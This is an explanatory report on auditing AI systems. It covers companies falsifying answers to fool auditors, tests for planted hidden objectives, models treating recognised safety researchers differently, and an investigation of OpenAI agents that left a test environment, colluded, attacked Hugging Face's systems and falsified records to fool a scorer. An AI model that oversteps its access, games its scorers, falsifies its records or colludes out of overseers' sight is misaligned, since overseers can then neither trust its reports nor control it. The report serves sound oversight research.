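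Cen and colleagues estimate the best performance possible at each level of fairness. The applicant's experts would train as few as seven small models, fit a curve to the results, and use a formula to predict where the curve would lie for a model as large as the employer's. If the employer's model falls far below the curve, a fairer model with similar performance should be possible. The experts would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the model and its training set, but not the model itself. Cen and colleagues have tested this method only on synthetic data and for one definition of fairness, so a court might not yet accept it.

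### When the company knows the questions

Black-box tests of an AI system reflect how it behaves in practice only if the auditor and ordinary users get answers from the same system. The company usually controls the answers both receive, so it can recognise the auditor's queries and send back better answers. This qualifies Cen and Alur's claim, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, that such tests are guaranteed to reflect behaviour in practice, whereas people can easily change their behaviour during an audit.

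Something similar has already happened with online advertising. According to a 2025 Reuters report cited in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam adverts it found, which was cheaper than checking advertisers systematically.

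A company can hide bias in a model by changing very few answers. In an audit of selection rates, the minimum is:

answers to change = (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

Suppose an auditor sends 400 queries, half from each group, and the gap is one percentage point above the limit. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by half a point (1 ÷ 200), so the company has to change only two answers to bring the gap down to the limit. If the smaller group has 40 people, changing one answer in that group is enough.

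The auditor can include queries whose true answers are already known, perhaps because someone submitted them earlier as an ordinary user. Godinot and colleagues call these canaries. If the company changes its answer to a canary, the auditor can detect the change. But with five canaries among the 400 queries, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised by the company, the auditor would have only about a 2% chance of catching a company that changed two answers.

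In August 2026, the researchers proposed an "oblivious audit", which hides the auditor's choice of questions from the company. The company and the auditor first agree on a large set of questions, such as 2,000. The company runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, so it cannot change them later. The auditor then picks 400 at random and retrieves their answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents the company from learning which answers the auditor reads. The auditor learns nothing about the other 1,600 answers.

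The company now has to falsify answers throughout the large set. Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for several datasets, assuming the company wanted to hide half of its gap and the auditor had 50 canaries.

| Data and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
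| Reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by sex | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement depends on how cautious the company is. A company that wants to be confident of passing needs a safety margin, because it doesn't know which answers the auditor will read. In these calculations, it removes the whole gap instead of half, so it changes twice the share of answers and is easier to catch. A company willing to accept a roughly even chance of failing could change the same share as in an ordinary audit, and the auditor would be no more likely to catch it with the canaries.

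The cryptography adds little overhead. Retrieving an entry from a one-gigabyte database took about 0.12 seconds and less than a megabyte of data. Running the model on the whole set and obtaining canaries that the company won't recognise are more demanding. The regulator also needs the power to impose the procedure, and the agreed set has to represent the people who use the system. When one group is very small, as in the hate speech data, even an audit with 50 canaries rarely detects anything.

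The commitment stops a company from changing its answers later but does not prove that they came from the model that users get. The company could prepare all of them with a fairer model, and only the canaries might reveal the substitution. A stronger method would run the company's actual model on encrypted queries, but Godinot and colleagues consider this too demanding for most uses at present.

### Looking for a hidden objective

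Even if the company is honest, the model's answers may conceal what the auditor is looking for. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden aim. They trained a language model to seek high scores from the system that graded its answers, even when this made the answers worse, and to conceal that aim. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found an objective planted in a model. Goyal and colleagues note that access to the model's weights and training data was enough to uncover the objective, while the team that could only send queries through an API (the interface a company offers to outside programmers) did not find it. This is good evidence that an auditor can find a planted objective without knowing in advance what it is. It is weaker evidence for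 any particular kind of access, because only one team lacked the weights and training data, and the other teams had both.

Sheshadri and colleagues made a larger comparison possible by training 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from examples and others from documents describing it. All were also trained to be less likely to admit to it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An investigation counted as a success if at least one guess was correct.

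The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write varied text openings, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. This method does not require access to the weights or activations, but many commercial chat services would not allow it, so an auditor may need special permission even for a black-box test.

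Tools that inspected or altered the model's internal processing helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training in concealment, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent was slightly less successful with these tools than with conversation alone. One tool, meant to make models more honest, caused them to report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

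The results don't contradict those of Anthropic's earlier game, because the agent did not have the training data that the successful human teams could search. But they show that access is of little use to an auditor who cannot interpret what it reveals. In one case, a tool found signs of programming-competition problems inside a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might have linked the signs to the cheating.

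How the researchers had trained the model often affected the success rate more than the choice of tool did. The average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type most resembles a commercial model with an objective its developer did not intend. The planted behaviours came from brief extra training, which can leave clear traces, so a tendency that developed gradually might be harder to find.

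### When the model recognises the auditor

A model can also respond differently to an auditor even if no one trained it to. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues reported in *user awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 study from the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, that the user's identity affects answers to questions unrelated to it.

The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which gives the model the email address of the user's account. They created 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude received the same tasks from each identity. It had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to requests that might be harmful.

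The average differences were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. But some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points. On borderline requests, it was also 7.3 points less likely to question her motives and 8.1 points more likely to help substantially. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effects.

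The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, including models from OpenAI and Google. Confidence fell in 22 models, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. The researchers found no evidence that any company had intended this or that the people concerned had asked for it.

The reasoning that many models write before answering may not show an auditor that the user's identity affected the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of these texts, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, although their answers still changed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the recognition is "no longer visible" in newer models. At least one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, is an exception and mentioned the user in 63% of cases.

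An auditor who uses a real work account may get different answers than an ordinary user would. Tests with invented names may also miss behaviour that only a recognised person would trigger, as Zhong and colleagues themselves conclude. An auditor can check for both problems by repeating the same tests under several identities. These results are not evidence that models hide dangerous behaviour from auditors. Rates of outright refusal hardly changed, and most of the tests measured what models wrote about themselves or how they graded others, not how they performed important work.

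Chiodo recommends examining what a model does when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real conversations do not let auditors anticipate new problems. Random samples and tests designed to provoke rare failures make up for each other's weaknesses, because a random sample will contain few or none of these failures, while a designed test gives the model more clues that it is being tested.

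## Outside investigators at OpenAI in 2026

Until recently, outsiders who tested the most advanced AI models often saw only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests miss problems that start earlier, while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Apollo had a recent example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The evidence of what they had done was in OpenAI's own records, and before the end of the month OpenAI let three outside researchers in to read some of it.

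### Six days and seven questions

Two of the three, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They published their findings on 26 August as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

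- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble ones the investigators had proposed in an earlier article on how to investigate such incidents. That article also listed three topics that the agreement left out: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. The agreement also ruled out examining the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's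 own investigation and planned repairs.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. At the Black Hat security conference, the company had described agents communicating without permission during training since May, and a compromise of its own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. Both fell outside the period. The investigators could therefore explain much of what happened in one week of July, but could not determine whether OpenAI should have anticipated it or whether its repairs would prevent another case.

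The outside investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis, worth about $400,000. They were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the public version and that they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained the main model, and its comments led to changes in emphasis and tone.

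The investigators secured one useful protection, a statement at the start of the public report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Readers can't check this, but the investigators would have had to change the statement if OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe it.

### What more time and data changed

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. For that visit, it searched for signs of intrusion and supplied the transcripts it found (records of an agent's actions and reasoning). The investigators worked with about 285 of these on their first two visits. Transcripts selected this way are useful for studying the break-in but poor evidence of how typical the behaviour was, just as Amsterdam's old investigation files were a poor guide to ordinary welfare applications.

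The investigators wrote down the gaps in their evidence, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. On the third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main communication channel, which brought their total to about 1,300. They also had about 1.2 million entries from the channel itself and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers at some length.

The investigators used the extra time to correct mistakes. For example, they had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name. A report based only on the original two days would have been faster to produce and tidier, but it would have included this error.

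To find out how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main channel. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because by the rule of three, even if they had traced all 100, up to 3% of all messages could have come from agents they had never seen. Many transcripts were also incomplete, so the investigators estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity.

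Even with these gaps, the investigators could answer most of the questions OpenAI had agreed to let them ask. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated, and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of those involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway, mostly to learn how to fool the program that scored their test. OpenAI had asked whether the test contributed to the attack, and it did, because many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed.

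Most of this rests on the agents' original reasoning rather than a company's summary of it, which makes it unusually good evidence about an internal incident. But some important facts still rest on OpenAI's word. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that this was false, but they could not take data directly from its infrastructure. They also could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too, so they could read what the model had done but could not test whether it would do the same in a slightly different situation.

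### Reading the transcripts with OpenAI's model

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than the three investigators could read in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Wijk and colleagues report that the agents made errors that nobody caught for some time, and that their reports often failed to highlight the most important findings. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make its conduct look more innocent or its plans more impressive. Checking their work by hand was hard because a short excerpt made little sense without the surrounding text. The investigators thought a reasonable human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

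They also could not rule out that the model had lied to them. They noticed no lies, but weren't confident they would have. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and it was now reading detailed accounts of that cooperation.

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained records that the agents had deliberately falsified. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment. More careful falsification would have been harder to find, so its absence from the report is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

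A model from another developer would have been more independent, though OpenAI might well have refused to send its confidential records to a competitor. A downloadable model running on OpenAI's own machines could have avoided that problem, though it would probably have been less capable. Comparing two models' accounts of the same transcripts would at least have shown where the accounts differed. The investigators defend what they did on the practical ground that nobody could have covered so much data in the time without AI. This is hard to dispute, but it is as much a reason to allow more time as to use AI.

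### A good precedent, on the company's terms

The investigators thought the exercise set an "excellent precedent" for outside investigations. They have a reasonable case, because OpenAI let them investigate while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them raw reasoning that companies normally keep secret, and responded to complaints about the data by providing more. The public also had a detailed outside account about six weeks after the events, whereas one for the Dutch student-grant formula took years.

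However, the company under investigation chose the dates, agreed only to questions it was willing to have answered, selected the first transcripts, supplied the model that read them and edited the result. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it makes the report much better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and had no mandate to confirm anything in it, so a reader who treats the two documents as confirming each other overestimates the support for OpenAI's version.

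A precedent can also set a low standard. Another company with an embarrassing incident could now offer outsiders two days and a short list of questions, and call that normal practice. OpenAI's next offer would determine whether August's terms became a starting point or the most that outsiders could expect.

### From "employee-like" access to approved colleagues

In September 2026, leaders of the big AI companies called for slower development, with evaluators working inside the companies as a first step (Apollo Research, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same level of access as its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, including that the company should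 have time to fix problems before an assessor published them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). This arrangement is common for security flaws, but for findings about how a model behaves, it mainly gives the company time to prepare a reply.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on those organisations' own announcements and on the passages that Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement.

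| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second study, of monitoring, provisionally agreed |
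| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for high scores | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

The four investigators do different jobs. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to the people whose model it is examining. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which would make it a second-party audit. Outsiders will learn little from Goodfire's work, but it may still prevent harm, perhaps more directly than a public report would, because the researchers who get the findings can act on them.

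Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disagreements with OpenAI to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

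Transluce will be able to examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. Most of the agents in the July incident were copies of an unreleased model. If an assessor found similar behaviour in such a model under this rule, they could tell the board's committee but not the public. This is stricter than the terms in August, when the investigators published their findings about the unreleased model.

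Apollo's conversations with staff are also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo needs to involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with an employee who is not on an approved list. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These rules protect OpenAI from gossip, but also from informal remarks that lead auditors to relevant records.

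Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". Maurice Chiodo made a similar point about the companies he has audited. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

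Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily invited credible organisations, but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Both judgments seem right, the second because an employee doesn't need an escort to speak to most colleagues.

### "One part of one model's training"

The first serious dispute came within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both men's statements, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety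 Pilot* (2026) also reports Meinke's complaint.

The four claims that Apollo had agreed to assess, which Mowshowitz quotes, show why the scope matters. They are that training did not encourage models to undermine OpenAI's control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

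Access to one part of one model's training could help an assessor check the first claim, but only for that part of that model. It would reveal almost nothing about the third claim, which covers everything OpenAI's staff have used their models for. To confirm that claim, an assessor would need a great many records of internal use, because any attempts may be rare. Nightingale reached the same conclusion in a memo, calling the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

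Meinke and Chen may be describing the same offer. OpenAI had planned Apollo's work in two stages and had described only what it would provide for the first. Chen spoke of "initial access", while Meinke spoke of the full scope. If OpenAI meant access to one part of one model's training as a beginning, the complaint was premature. However, its November announcement had promised more than that even for the first stage: several models, training records, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

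Apollo Research had said beforehand that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it had called its right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Meinke's complaint was the first real test of how much exercising that right could achieve. By early December, the complaint had produced publicity and an annoyed reply, but no announced change in access.

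### Can an auditor be too close?

Auditors who work inside a company may come to see things as its staff do, or may soften a finding so that the company invites them back. The best evidence for this worry comes from METR itself, in a footnote to the August report. Wijk and colleagues explain there that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

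Few auditors would admit to such pressure. The admission makes the report easier to trust, but it also raises doubts because readers can't tell which sentences the pressure changed. A list of the disputed passages, even without the confidential details, would have helped.

METR refused OpenAI's money but still needs access that only the company can grant. OpenAI's assessors have only part of the protection that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. Those who work unpaid don't depend on OpenAI's fees, but the company chose all of them. Its rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods can reduce the temptation of a future job there, but not the temptation to stay on good terms with the company so as to be asked again.

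Still, the three non-profit and research groups that have worked most closely with OpenAI on these questions have all shown signs of independence. METR's staff helped to publish a very unflattering account of OpenAI's agents. Transluce announced the weaknesses of its own agreement before starting work, and Apollo started a public dispute in its first month. In November, a METR report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research alarmed many people in the field, as NPR notes. These examples can't show what an auditor decided not to write.

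Investigators who kept a greater distance from OpenAI would not have produced a better account of the July incident, because the agents' reasoning was in private records and the main model was not available to the public. Testing OpenAI's released products from outside would have revealed almost nothing about the incident. Experiments on auditors' access similarly suggest that greater access helps auditors find hidden behaviour.

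Outside assessors should keep their access, but a regulator or another independent body should choose them and settle disputes over scope. They could then criticize the company with less fear of losing that access. The committee that hears Transluce's complaints is a small step in this direction, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's own board.

### What the law required

No law required OpenAI to let in the August investigators or the November assessors. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the closest thing to an audit law for such companies in California, where OpenAI is based. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing a new model's risks. A company that involved none can comply by stating so. An earlier version would have required yearly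 independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers four kinds of event:

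- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

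"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. An intrusion that injures nobody and does less damage than that falls outside the first three categories, no matter how many agents take part or how far they get.

The fourth category is closer to what happened in July, but a lawyer could argue either way. The agents falsified some of their records, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, their stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. It isn't obvious that a test's scorer counts as the company's "controls or monitoring". The test was designed to measure hacking ability, so OpenAI could not easily argue that it was designed to provoke deception. But someone would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That requires evidence about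 what the agents might have done in other circumstances, which the August agreement had placed out of scope.

Lawmakers had reason to choose a narrow definition, since a duty to report every odd action by every agent would overwhelm a small state office. However, near misses are often the best warning of a later disaster, and a definition mostly limited to deaths or injuries will exclude many of them. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from public records requests. The public will get only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027, so even a reportable incident would not by itself have produced anything like the August report.

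The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would introduce audit duties. According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that US officials lack the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and has offered outside organisations such as Apollo as the alternative. The argument about expertise has some merit, since the people best able to read these transcripts mostly work for AI companies or a handful of small research groups. But a government could hire those research groups and give them a legal right to the records. Without that right, Apollo would still have to negotiate with OpenAI over what it may examine, as it did in December, even if audits were required.

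## Auditing AI inside government: New York City, the IRS, British police and the Netherlands

Government auditors often have a legal right to see records, which Apollo lacked at OpenAI. US inspectors general can demand documents from the agencies they oversee, and most national audit offices have similar powers. Their work matters because people cannot switch to another tax office or police force if theirs uses a bad model. But the right to see records is useful only if somebody has kept them. Many of the difficulties in recent US and European audits arose before anyone had tested a model.

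### Finding out which systems exist

An auditor who wants to examine a city's AI needs a list of the systems the city uses. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, found that New York City had no complete list. His staff had looked at a sample of city agencies, including the police and the schools, between January 2019 and November 2022, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*.

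Officials at the Department of Buildings told the auditors that the department had no AI policy because it didn't use AI. But owners of buildings over six storeys must have their facades inspected every five years, and the department let the inspectors use AI to look for defects, in addition to any required hands-on inspection. The newspaper Forum noted that the department did not ask inspectors to report when they used AI. An agency that lists only the software it runs itself will leave out tools like these, even though a missed crack is equally dangerous whoever runs the software.

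DiNapoli's office published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. The city had "partially implemented" all three recommendations from 2023, according to Smart Cities Dive. It had defined AI, set up a steering committee, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun to assess the risks of some tools. It still had no requirements for approving tools and no procedures for ensuring data quality or monitoring accuracy and bias. The city relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some of the risk assessments were voluntary.

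The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That doesn't answer the criticism. The count may have risen because agencies are reporting more honestly or because they are using more tools, and it doesn't show how many tools they left out.

Federal agencies have the same problem. The US Department of Agriculture reports about 84 uses of AI and updates the list once a year from what its own offices submit. Its inspector general warned that self-reporting can create "a false sense of security" and contribute to shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without approval (FedManager, *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*). At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), auditors received several differing lists of AI projects during one evaluation. TIGTA (2025), the Treasury inspector general who oversees the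 IRS, recommended searching network traffic logs for visits to outside AI services.

Such logs are valuable because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. With two independent lists, an auditor can even estimate how many tools are on neither, using a method that ecologists use to count animals:

total number of tools ≈ (tools on the first list × tools on the second list) ÷ tools on both

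Suppose an agency reports 84 tools. The auditor finds 40 in purchase records and network logs, and 28 of those are also on the agency's list. The estimated total is 84 × 40 ÷ 28 = 120, so the agency has left out about 36. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a tool more likely to be on the other. In practice, a tool bought under a big contract will probably appear on both lists and a free chatbot on neither, so the true total is likely to be higher than 120.

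In 2025, New York's City Council passed laws that require the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office will analyse the tools that agencies use, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. It was due by June 2026. In July, City Hall told reporters that work was moving ahead and that the budget included six posts, but by late August it had announced nothing more.

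Six people can't examine every tool in a city government of this size, so they would have to focus on the riskiest ones, which they can't identify without the complete list. Still, even a small office could be an improvement if it is independent. The Office of Technology and Innovation, which currently guides agencies on AI, also builds its own products, including MyCity, an online portal for city services on which the city had spent $100 million. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* found that the portal's AI chatbot appeared "unable to provide accurate or consistent information". That record makes the office poorly suited to judge other agencies' chatbots, and even less suited to judge its own.

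### High-impact AI at the IRS

The federal government has stricter rules than New York City for assessing risk. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set them out in Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Under the memo, a use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. This single category replaced separate Biden-era categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety.

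Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The assessment must cover the system's purpose, the quality and suitability of its data, and the harm it might do, and someone who did not build the system must review it. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who use it and, where appropriate, give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply these rules to their existing systems. They were supposed to stop using any that did not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver. The IRS has added the requirements to its own AI governance policy.

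The phrase "principal basis" leaves an agency some of the freedom that New York employers have under the hiring law, because an official who reads a score before signing a decision can argue that the score was only one consideration. The memo limits this freedom by presuming that certain uses are high-impact, such as detecting fraud in government services, but an agency can override the presumption.

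On 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service, the Treasury inspector general published *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, a review of how well the IRS was following the rules. The auditors looked at the documents for five uses of AI. One had documents describing the testing procedures staff had used, but the other four had no testing documents, as Bracken reported in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

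IRS managers and data scientists told the auditors that they had checked the data in every case and had considered whether it suited the purpose. They may have done so. The auditors found that records were missing, and nobody has shown that the models are faulty. But without records, an auditor cannot tell whether staff only looked for blanks and duplicates or also asked what the label measured. Five cases are also too few to show how common missing records are. If the cases were a random sample, the true share without documentation could be from about 28% to more than 99%.

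The managers accepted that better documentation would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they had not made it a priority to write down or standardise the checks. The inspector general recommended both, and the IRS replied that it agreed and had already done so.

The IRS has hundreds of uses for AI and had also not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). Bracken reports that the agency promised to finish the impact assessments for high-impact systems already in use "as of November 2026", which could mean either the deadline for the assessments or the date for deciding which systems needed one. Either way, the IRS was still using high-impact systems months after the April deadline without having finished their assessments. The memo required it to stop using those systems until the assessments were finished,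 unless it had waivers for them.

The public can see fewer than half of the IRS's uses of AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 active uses in June 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65 of these were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. That leaves 61, the number the Treasury listed in its public inventory, up from 49 a year earlier, according to FedScoop. Some secrecy is justified, because knowing how the IRS selects returns for audit could help people evade tax. But official auditors are the only outsiders who can check the undisclosed systems, and GAO found that some tools were missing even from the internal inventory.

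The IRS also has fewer people to do the work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in 2025 that an "AI boom" would partly make up for severe staff cuts. But GAO found that several units had cut staff who supported AI, leaving skills gaps that "could greatly affect" the agency's ability to use it, FedScoop reported. IT staff fell by 16%. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations.

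Staff shortages don't fully explain the missing assessments, because inspectors at other departments found that leaders chose to put speed first. The Department of Agriculture also missed the April deadline, and its inspector general concluded that it had prioritised AI implementation over cybersecurity and governance, according to MeriTalk. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, leaders wanted staff to have AI chat tools quickly, and the inspector general found that an "emphasis on reducing barriers to innovation influenced oversight decisions", FedScoop reported.

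Those leaders could point to the same OMB memo, which tells agencies to remove barriers to AI as well as manage its risks. They could also reasonably argue that if an approved chatbot takes a year to arrive, staff will use an unapproved one, and the agency will know even less about what they type into it. That is a good reason to keep assessments of low-risk tools short, but it doesn't justify the gaps at the IRS, where staff had apparently already done the checks and only needed to write them down.

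### Testing for bias without data on ethnicity

An agency can have a complete inventory of its models and still never test a model for bias. The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, whose model scores households that include nearly half the population, confirmed that it had never audited the model for bias.

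Privacy law is a poor excuse in either case. Rotterdam's model used more than 300 characteristics, including age and sex, so the city could have compared its flags for men and women. CNAF knows its recipients' ages and family situations and whether they receive a disability benefit. Both agencies also knew what their investigators had found, so they could have calculated how often flags were wrong in each of these groups without collecting new data.

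Bias by ethnic origin is harder to test for because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion or health unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the prohibition also covers information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, so an auditor cannot easily avoid it by guessing ethnicity from surnames.

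The prohibition exists because governments have misused such data. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax office €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data in the childcare benefit scandal. Parents affected by the scandal might reasonably object to a new government file on everyone's ethnicity, even one meant to detect discrimination.

Amsterdam used nationality, which is not on the list of specially protected data, to test Smart Check. But nationality is an imperfect proxy for ethnic origin. Many people whose parents or grandparents came from Turkey or Morocco are Dutch citizens, so an audit by citizenship would count them with the majority and could miss discrimination against them.

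There are several exceptions to the European rule:

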